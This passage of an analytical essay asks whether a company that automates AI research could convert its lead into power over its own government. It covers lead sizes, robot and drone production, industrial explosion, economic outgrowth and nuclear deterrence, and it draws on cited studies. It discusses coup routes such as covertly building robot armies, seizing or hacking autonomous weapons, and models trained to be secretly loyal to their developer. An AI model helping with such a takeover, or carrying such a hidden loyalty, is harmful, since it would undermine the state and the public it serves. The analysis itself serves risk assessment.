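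Theft could have a much larger effect, however. A rival that stole the model's files would get the leader's AI researchers and many of their discoveries. If it had the chips to run the model, it could close most of the software gap at once. The leader would have to protect the files from competitors and intelligence agencies for as long as it wanted to stay ahead.

Governments could also deliberately keep the lead small. Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell access to any model they use internally. The state and everyone else could then use the leader's best AI, although the company would still control it and could have trained it to be secretly loyal. She also considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be hard to do precisely and would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe.

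### What a four-month lead would be worth

Suppose one company fully automates its AI research on 1 January, its closest rival does so on 1 May, and no discoveries leak in the meantime. By 1 May, the leader has made four months of progress that the rival still has to make. The size of this lead depends on how fast the leader progressed after automation.

| Leader's speed after automation | Leader's advantage on 1 May, in progress at the recent pace | Comparable distance |
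| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 4 months | The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 |
| Three times as fast | 1 year | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview |
| Nine times as fast (Forethought's case) | 3 years | From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview |

In the ninefold case, the gap between the leader's model and its rival's would be like the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-4, though both models would be far better than either of these. A two-month lead, which is closer to the leads that American companies have recently had over each other, would still amount to a year and a half of progress.

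Progress at nine times the recent speed would require an enormous improvement in software. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency has tripled each year, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. Over three years, that multiplies effective compute by about 1,700 to 3,400. At ninefold speed, this would happen in four months, and with a fixed number of chips, software would have to supply all of it. By comparison, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. At three times the recent speed, software efficiency would have to improve only 12- to 15-fold in four months, which seems much easier to achieve.

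The leader might also not stay this far ahead for long. If both companies continued at ninefold speed, the rival would remain three years of progress behind. But suppose that by 1 May the leader had used up the improvements its chips allowed, and its progress returned to the old pace. The rival would then go through the same acceleration from May through August. By 1 September the leader would be 40 months of progress beyond the level at which both companies automated their research, and the rival 36 months beyond it, so the lead would be back to four months.

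The state could be further behind the leader than the rival is. If the state took six months to approve and install new models, on 1 May it would be using one from the previous November, before either company had automated its research. In the ninefold case, the state would be more than three years of progress behind, even if that model had been the leader's best at the time.

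## How AI capability could become physical power

If a company got three years of AI progress ahead of its closest rival, it would have better plans and designs than anyone else. But to resist the police, it would still need people or machines that can act in the physical world.

### From a design to a working force

Military equipment usually goes through four stages: research and design, testing prototypes and fixing what fails, production in quantity, and deployment. Deployment includes moving, supplying and repairing the equipment, and coordinating it with everything else.

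AI would speed up some of these stages much more than others. Research is largely thought and computation, so extra copies of a good model help most there. The duration of testing depends more on how long a machine takes to overheat, wear out or crash. Simulations can replace some tests, but engineers can only simulate what they understand fairly well, and they understand new kinds of machines least.

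Suppose a new system normally takes ten years: four for research and design, three for testing and three for setting up production. If AI did the research and design instantly, six years would remain. If better designs also halved the testing time, four and a half years would remain. Even with instant research and design, the company would have to test the system and set up production six times as fast to finish in one year.

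A company might take control of weapons the state already owns instead of producing its own. Davidson and colleagues describe four routes to a coup with military AI. One is to build a new force, and the other three depend on the state having deployed autonomous weapons. Those weapons might obey one person because of a flawed chain of command, be secretly designed to serve their developer, or be vulnerable to hacking. A state that buys from several suppliers and keeps human soldiers would be much harder to overpower through these three routes.

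### How many researchers the chips could supply

Davidson and colleagues claim that AI from a single project could do much more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Their claim rests on an estimate of the AI workforce in 2030:

1. The largest AI company might have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do 2 × 10^15 basic calculations per second (FLOP/s). At 40% use, that gives roughly 10^23 FLOP/s.
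2. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
3. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, dividing the first figure by the second gives the 1 million to 10 billion copies mentioned earlier.
4. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. The copies would therefore do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people.

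About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, counted as full-time workers.

| Computation per copy (FLOP/s) | Copies | Equivalent human workers | Compared with the world's researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^17 | 1 million | 5 million | a quarter as many |
| 10^16 | 10 million | 50 million | 2.5 times as many |
| 10^15 | 100 million | 500 million | 25 times as many |
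| 10^13 | 10 billion | 50 billion | 2,500 times as many |

At the low end, the company would have fewer AI researchers than the world has human ones. The numbers would be equal if each copy needed about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But doing ten years of the whole world's research in six months would take 20 times the world's researchers, or 400 million, so each copy would have to run on about 10^15 FLOP/s. The claim about military research would require fewer copies, because military research is only part of the total.

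Davidson and colleagues think the upper end of the range is more plausible, because recent AI progress suggests that AI needs less computation than the highest brain estimates imply. They also expect further efficiency gains once AI does AI research. Greater skill could also make up for having fewer copies. They cite a finding that a worker three standard deviations above the median is 25 times as productive as the median worker. If every copy were that good, 5 million would do the work of 125 million ordinary researchers. So the strong claim holds only if the number of copies is in the upper part of the range or the copies are much more skilled than ordinary researchers. It also assumes that the company uses all its chips for this work, leaving none to serve the customers who pay for them.

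The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked around the clock could do about a month's thinking in a day. That might matter most in a crisis, because officials would still need time to meet and sleep. It would matter less in a laboratory, where 50 billion researchers would have to share the same test equipment.

### The case for a rapid, secret build-up

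Davidson and colleagues think AI could make a private army quicker to build and easier to hide. AI systems could design weapons much faster than human researchers, and robots could then make them without human workers who might report the project.

Davidson and colleagues imagine two kinds of people who might build a private military force. A head of state or senior officer might abuse military procurement to build a personal guard. The head of an AI company with a near monopoly might build a wide range of factories and general-purpose robots, and use them to make weapons only when the government tried to break up the company. They consider it "riskier and less plausible" for a chief executive to start by building a secret army.

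More plausibly, therefore, the company would build its factories openly and sell ordinary products, hiding only what it might later do with the factories. Davidson and colleagues compare this to Britain, whose lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it conquer territory around the world. But British industry belonged to thousands of firms and needed people to run its machines, whereas a few executives might control an industry run by AI.

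They also explain why a government might not prevent such an empire from forming. Antitrust cases often take years, and a monopoly can be legal in the United States if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. The company could spread its assets among subsidiaries and lobby for delay. A government with strong emergency powers could act without waiting for an antitrust court, but it would first have to recognise an emergency.

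It is unclear how quickly the company could switch to making weapons. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars. Robots wouldn't need retraining, but the factory would still need different tools and parts. If the company started only after the government had moved against it, even a few months would probably be too long. It would have to prepare some of the conversion beforehand, which would make the project less innocent and easier to detect.

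The company would also need a great many robots before it could do without human workers, and people in ordinary factories would have to build the first ones. The robots would have to be reliable. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, a factory that runs 99% of the time loses about five hours a month, and many industrial customers want 99.99%, or about three minutes of downtime a month. The robot maker Agility has demonstrated that reliability in some specific tasks, but not in general-purpose work.

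Materials are another constraint. Chips, motors and refined metals come from long supply chains. Forethought notes that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. A company could stockpile parts, but only as many as its suppliers could make.

Even if the company had enough finished machines, it would not know whether they would work together against a real opponent. Armies discover failures of coordination in exercises and early defeats. A company planning a single surprise attack could not learn from a defeat, and large exercises would be hard to explain. Better simulations might reduce the uncertainty, but the company would find out how accurate they were only when it attacked.

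### How fast factories could make robots

Robot production is small today compared with the size of an army. Denain and Rivière, who work at Epoch AI, estimate recent output as follows:

| Type | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid robots | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
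| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

At the 2025 rate of global production, it would take about 80 years to make one humanoid robot for every active-duty member of the US armed forces. Production is growing fast, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to estimate how much faster robot production could grow if robots became very useful. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter production sped up from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with enormous government funding. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge today would double the output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months, and of drones every 10 to 16 months.

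During the war in Ukraine, production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, rose to more than 2 million a year, according to Denain and Rivière. It began in artisan workshops without conventional factories, so a country or company could expand drone production sooner than production of humanoid robots. But millions of drones did not bring either side a quick victory. To defeat a large state with drones, an AI company would probably have to make far more of them or use them much better.

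Humanoid robots are built in factories, which take 6 to 9 months to construct in China with unlimited funding and usually two years or more in Western countries. Making 10 million robots a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes for the joints. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

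Denain and Rivière conclude that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, matching the number of active-duty US military personnel would take six weeks to three months. However, these figures are for worldwide production, and being able to work in a warehouse does not make a humanoid able to do a soldier's job.

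Benjamin Todd is much more optimistic about scaling. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), he estimates that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year within five years. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each when he wrote, and he assumes that costs fall by 20% every time production doubles, so a thousandfold increase in production would bring the cost down to about $11,000. He took current output to be about 10,000 robots a year. To reach a billion in five years, output would have to grow tenfold every year, or double about every 3.6 months.

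That is much faster than any of the wartime cases. Todd reasons from the amount of material that car factories process, but a converted car factory would still need gearboxes that nobody yet makes in such numbers. Denain and Rivière's estimate therefore looks more convincing if humans are still doing the engineering.

Superhuman engineers might find designs that avoid the scarce parts. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out both superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, though they expect such robots to speed up production after the first few waves.

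### An industrial explosion

If robots could build factories and more robots, a shortage of human workers would no longer limit industry. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. It would require machines controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can do.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the whole industrial system could copy itself if robots replaced the workers. He used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, which show how much steel, electricity and machinery each industry needs. Assuming no new technology, he found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Most of the acceleration comes from reinvesting more of the output. Today, people consume about four fifths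 of what they produce, and extra factories would have no one to staff them.

Growth would start more slowly because the first robots and automated factories do not yet exist. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière.

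Other estimates allow for faster growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots could double within months even if robot makers funded expansion only from their own profits. It also uses fruit flies to illustrate how fast industry might eventually grow if advanced technology could build useful robots that copy themselves as quickly as the flies do. This comparison concerns what is physically possible and doesn't estimate how long people or AI systems would need to develop such robots.

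Energy needs may slow this growth. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a post on the same subject, argued that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels would take longer to double than the post assumed, because the panels must first produce enough energy to make their replacements and another factory. Binder finds that switching from fossil fuels to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

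Sceptics also doubt that AI would remove the delays in heavy industry. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that chip plants and power projects take a long time to build and depend on scarce resources that are also slow to develop. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving cars work but will take years to replace most taxis because the company needs factories and regulatory approval. Binder's calculation is a good answer to the claim that industry cannot grow this fast. However, someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), reasonably objected that it barely addressed how likely such growth was.

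Binder points out that industrial capacity is the basis of military power, and that a two-year head start would mean four times the production if output doubles every year. AI companies have had much shorter leads. At the same growth rate, a company four months ahead would have only 26% more production than a rival that started from the same size. In software, four months might amount to three years of progress if research became nine times as fast. The advantage in manufacturing would be much smaller, unless the company's better AI also made its factories grow faster.

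### Outgrowing everyone else

A country that grew much faster than the others might dominate them without fighting. In August 2025, Tom Davidson gave two arguments for this possibility in a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, though he described his conclusions as speculative.

His main argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. With AGI, a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. A simple equation for this is dY/dt = aY², where Y is the size of the economy and a is a constant. The percentage growth rate is then aY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

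The size after t years is Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size. Suppose a = 0.05 and two countries start at sizes 1 and 0.5. At first the larger grows at 5% a year and the smaller at 2.5%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay at 2. Here it reaches 11 by year 18 because the larger country's growth has sped up much more, to 50% a year, while the smaller one is still growing at less than 5%. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then.

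Trade weakens this argument. If the two countries traded so freely that each one's growth depended on their combined output, they would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay at 2. A group of smaller countries could also outgrow the leader. Three countries of size 0.5 that traded only with one another would have a combined size of 1.5 and grow faster than the country of size 1.

Davidson therefore thinks a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States has about 25%, and together with its allies it already has more than half. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be a little over 70%.

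The leader would also have to accept some lost output from cutting back trade, and stop others from copying its technology. Davidson is least sure that it could stop the copying, because robots and chips are hard to keep from other countries, and companies that sell AI abroad help those countries build better factories. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. A country could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort, which he thinks might happen after a coup or if a group of allies tried to outgrow their authoritarian rivals.

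His other argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of energy in space could build an economy far larger than any on Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, which would preserve its lead without increasing it. A company would have to overpower its own government before it could expand into space, so this argument has little bearing on how large a lead it would need.

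Growth would slow if the economy ran short of something that AI and robots could not supply. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that the physical limits on land and energy are orders of magnitude above current use, but shortages of power plants or permits could come much sooner. Work that only people can do could also limit growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it needed more workers. Growth could also slow if people consumed more of the output or governments restricted the robots. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

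### A company instead of a country

A company starts from a much smaller base. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which would be about $33 billion over a full year at that rate. World output is about $100 trillion, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's annual revenue would therefore equal about 0.03% of world output or, taking the US share as 25%, about 0.13% of US output. These percentages overstate Anthropic's size because output counts only the value a company adds, and Anthropic pays much of its revenue to suppliers.

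Davidson considers how one company might outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's high-quality cognitive labour. It would then have to acquire most of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of it nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time.

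Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, and said he would bet against monthly doubling. If capital doubled yearly, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the company might act after a software intelligence explosion, with much better AI than he had assumed. He said this made fast enough growth more plausible, but he still called the outcome unlikely.

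A company would need less economic output to overpower one state than to overtake the rest of the world. The US military budget is about $1 trillion a year, or 4% of US output. A company that controlled a few percent of the economy and spent all of it on weapons could match that budget. It would still lack the ships, bases and trained people that the armed forces have accumulated over decades, so one year of matching the budget would not make it as strong as the US military. But a company may be able to mount a military challenge with far less than half of national output.

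The state can also slow a company in ways other countries can't, such as by taxing it. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, compared with about every 12 months if it reinvested everything. A tax of half the company's output would slow its growth by roughly as much and give the government as much to spend as the company had left. The government could use the money to build its own robots.

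The state can also seize the company's factories, which are even harder to move than data centres. The company would therefore have more to lose as it built more factories, until they gave it enough force to defend itself. Davidson expects such a company to lobby hard, and thinks the government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene.

A company can stop its technology from spreading more easily than a government can, because it can refuse to sell, while a government has to restrain thousands of competing firms. But Christiano's objection applies here too, since a company that stops selling has less money for physical capital. If it sells, its customers grow as well, as trading partners do in Davidson's argument.

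### How often leads compound in RAND's model

Sytsma's RAND report examines when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. He models a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware that runs it. In some versions of the model, the gap in other capital also adjusts slowly.

A lead can grow in three ways. Better AI can speed up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. Wider use can produce experience that improves the AI, leading to still wider use. The leader can also spend its higher income on hardware, use more AI, and earn still more. A chip shortage can protect the leader, because it can afford to expand faster than the follower.

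Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The lead faded in about 20% of runs. In about half, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead.

These percentages are not probabilities for the real world, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The most important number describes whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows by itself. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value means that the lead feeds its own growth. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had a positive value. The gap reached 100-fold in 1,942 runs with a positive value, about 78% of the expected number, but in only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so. The results are therefore much more informative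 about what would follow from self-improving AI than about whether AI will improve itself in this way.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest policy he tested restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI. In the cases with self-improving AI, it did so only about 12% of the time, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier.

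The gaps also took years to form. According to Sytsma's summary, which has the same title as the report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three. Without an intelligence explosion, the median was 14.5 years. Sytsma cautions that the model covers income and not military power.

A company would need to grow more than the leader in Sytsma's model. If Anthropic's revenue grew 100-fold relative to the US economy, it would still be about 13% of the economy's size. The state could also use stronger policies than the model's follower, which has to slow a foreign rival from outside. A company's own government could stop its chip deliveries, refuse permits for its power plants or take over its factories, as long as it acted before the company could resist.

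## What nuclear weapons change

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a company that could outproduce their armies would still have to deal with those weapons. They let a weak country deter a much stronger one. For example, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but little ability to make it do anything it strongly objects to.

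Nuclear weapons protect a state from an AI company only if the company cannot prevent retaliation and the state would be willing to use them against a company. Nearly all the published debate is about rivalry between countries, so it deals with the first condition but rarely with the second.

### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If two countries both have it, neither can attack the other without expecting its own destruction. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. States protect their second-strike capability by hiding, moving or burying their weapons, or by keeping several kinds.

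Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, described three ways to take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all the other side's weapons before they were launched, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks through which leaders order a launch. Or it could build missile defences that stopped any missiles the other side launched. An attacker could also combine these methods, using missile defences against weapons that survived a first strike.

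Disabling the networks might not be enough, because some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone.

Deterrence can also fail without any new technology. Pimpale points out that it does not work if the attacker doesn't care about the losses, or if everyone expects the defending leader not to retaliate.

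### Stopping nearly every weapon

Suppose an attacker faces 100 nuclear weapons and has a 99% chance of stopping each one, by any method. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker would therefore probably be hit by at least one weapon, even though it would stop 99 on average. The chance that two or more get through is about 26%.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | None of 10 gets through | None of 100 gets through | None of 1,000 gets through |
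| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The attacker would have to make its failures a hundred times rarer to raise its chance of complete success against 100 weapons from 37% to 99%. The defender can cancel out a tenfold reduction in the attacker's failure rate by building ten times as many weapons. A large average advantage is therefore much less useful against nuclear weapons than in an ordinary battle, where an army that destroys 99% of its opponents has won.

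Real failures would be correlated. A decoy that fooled the attacker's software once would probably fool it everywhere, and one undetected submarine could launch many weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker's plan has a 90% chance of working as designed, in which case it stops each weapon with 99.9% probability. In the other 10% of cases, the defender has an unexpected countermeasure, and the plan stops each weapon with only 91% probability. The average is still 99%. The chance that nothing gets through rises to about 81%, but in the bad case about nine weapons get through. Shared causes of failure can make complete success more likely while also making failure much worse.

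The attacker would not know these probabilities either. Nobody can test a first strike against every submarine at once, and Winter-Levy notes that even probing the other side's command networks might look like the start of an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. If the president thought there was a one in ten chance that the system was wrong, it would hardly matter whether its stated confidence was 99% or 99.99%.

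Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to stop every retaliatory weapon. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. US policy has long followed a different approach, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgment that depends on the leader and on what is at stake. Even under damage limitation, each weapon that gets through might kill hundreds of thousands of people.

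### The case that AI could undo deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claim. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, even over a nuclear power, and that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough. He expects superhuman AI to find and sabotage hidden weapons and greatly improve missile defences.

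His conclusion depends on two assumptions. Billions of AI researchers would have to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories would have to mass-produce the resulting designs, building, for example, thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The second assumption is harder to reconcile with a lead of only months, because factories take longer than that to build. For such short leads he relies more on hacking and smaller numbers of drones, but states have designed their arsenals to survive the loss of computer networks.

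Aschenbrenner supports his claim with the Gulf War, in which he thinks a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the simulations described earlier suggest that the lead would have helped much less against a more competent army.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious paper published by OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made what was once a century's worth of progress. The last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be 50 years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Such progress could make submarines easier to find and so threaten strategic stability.

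The whole argument depends on the tenfold acceleration of research, and Pruet and colleagues do not claim to know whether it will happen. They write that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but also two researchers who think AI might slow science down by helping people make good predictions from wrong theories. Even if research became ten times as fast, somebody would still have to build the sensors and spread them through the oceans.

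Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because undoing it costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leader's cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker.

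A tenfold saving would bring that interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In his example of the ratio reversing, Pimpale prices the interceptor at $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. These prices are illustrative, but the accounts he cites also suggest that a tenfold saving is ambitious. At two space launch companies, research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and production and launches the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI did everything except production and launches for free, total costs would fall two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because part of that cost is also office work, and he expects larger savings on defence products, which need more paperwork and staff with security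 clearances.

His argument also requires the defender's costs to stay high. China's AI has lagged behind that of the United States by seven months on average. If the defender got similar AI after the same delay, it would get most of the same savings long before the attacker finished building.

Some scholars think deterrence was weakening even before advanced AI. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology is making it harder for states to protect their arsenals in the traditional ways, by hardening them against attack and concealing them. According to Lieber's summary of the paper, more accurate weapons have undermined hardening, and better remote sensing has undermined concealment. Their conclusion assumes that accuracy and sensing will keep improving faster than hardening and concealment. Carr and MacDonald, two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute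 of Technology, objected that improvements in many types of technology do not imply a dramatically new era, and asked for much stronger evidence.

Lieber and Press had warned more than ten years earlier that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia or China with a first strike, according to a review published by ISSF. The United States has not tried, which may be because they were wrong about the capability, but a president who believed them might also have been unwilling to take the risk.

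### The case that deterrence would hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could make hidden weapons easier to find, but they think the defender can respond more easily. It can use decoys, cover roads with netting or move its launchers faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. These measures only have to create enough doubt, because the attacker needs near certainty about every kind of weapon at the same time. Missile defence is also expensive. Winter-Levy mentions US discussions about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's.

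Their argument makes the technical assumption that the defender has time to respond. They compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than states can adapt, an attack might work for a limited time. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, though never well enough for a splendid first strike, which would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

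AI could open such a window without the defender noticing. The defender would see new sensors across an ocean or tens of thousands of new interceptors, but it would not see better software for analysing data that a state already collects. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, but they expect testing, military bureaucracy and leaders' caution to slow the attacker.

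The political scientist James Fearon reaches a firmer conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI will not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, because both tasks are too complex, nobody can test them under real conditions, and the defender has too many alternatives. Even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

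Fearon's argument assumes that even a very capable AI cannot make up for the lack of tests. This is plausible because a simulation needs facts that the opponent hides, and an AI does not get those facts just by being intelligent. But Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could infer many secrets from unprotected information. If it could, simulations would become more reliable, and Fearon's conclusion would be less secure.

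AI might also make secrets easier to keep. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND's Edward Geist that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Geist has also suggested that finding everything at once may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far. Geist's view holds only if deception improves at least as fast as detection. A defender with much worse AI might not keep up, though cheap decoys would help somewhat.

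The sceptics' case looks stronger for a lead of a few months between countries that can both build advanced AI than for one where one side gets decades of progress ahead before the other responds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that no particular level of AI may be decisive by itself. An AI at level 30 might defeat an opponent whose AI is at level 15, but not one whose AI is at level 29. A nuclear state therefore doesn't have to match the leader, as long as it can keep the gap from becoming very large.

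### Fear of losing the deterrent

A state may react long before AI can disarm it. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes RAND workshops on this danger. Even a modest improvement in combining data about a country's missiles might lead that country to acquire more weapons or consider striking first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

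*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this to a race for superintelligence. If an American project could undo nuclear deterrence, Russia and China would have reason to attack its data centres and chip plants before it finished. They might consider a limited attack less dangerous than permanent insecurity. A state that already doubts its deterrent is more likely to react this way. Horowitz (2026) thinks that states more confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to integrate AI in ways that could cause rapid escalation.

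### A company against its home state

A government could hardly use nuclear weapons against a company on its own territory. Doing so would kill its own citizens and contaminate its own land, and a conventional bomb or a cut power line would stop a data centre just as well. The company's executives would know this, so they would have little reason to believe a nuclear threat.

A desperate government might consider a nuclear strike if every other method had failed and the target were remote. But by then the police and conventional armed forces would already have lost, so the nuclear threat would do little to preserve normal government.

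Nuclear-armed governments have fallen from within. In October 1999 the Pakistani army overthrew the elected government, less than a year and a half after the country's first nuclear tests. In August 1991 coup plotters in the Soviet Union isolated President Gorbachev and took the briefcase he needed to authorise a launch. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers would not attack the crowds defending the Russian parliament. Nuclear weapons were no use to Gorbachev or the plotters, and the Soviet Union still had more than 20,000 of them when it dissolved that December.

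The calculation about stopping 100 weapons is therefore mostly irrelevant to a company trying to overpower its own government. The company needs to withstand arrests and power cuts, or control the people who order them, but it does not need to find the government's nuclear submarines.

The arsenal could even make the government more dependent on the company. If a foreign rival used advanced AI to look for American submarines, the US government would want AI at least as good to help hide them. If only one American company could supply it, the government would be reluctant to raid that company's offices. Katzke and Futerman warn that AI powerful enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home.

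### The same company against a foreign nuclear power

Suppose the same American company came into conflict with Russia. Russian police could close its local offices but could not reach its data centres in the United States. To shut those down, Russia would have to use spies, hackers or missiles. A missile attack on a data centre in Indiana would be an attack on the United States, so the American nuclear arsenal would protect the company. This protection would last only as long as the American government wanted to provide it.

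If the company tried to disarm Russia, it would have to stop nearly every weapon. Russia would probably hold the United States responsible and retaliate against American cities, so the US government would have a very strong reason to stop the company first. The attack could go ahead only if that government agreed to it, did not know about it or could no longer prevent it.

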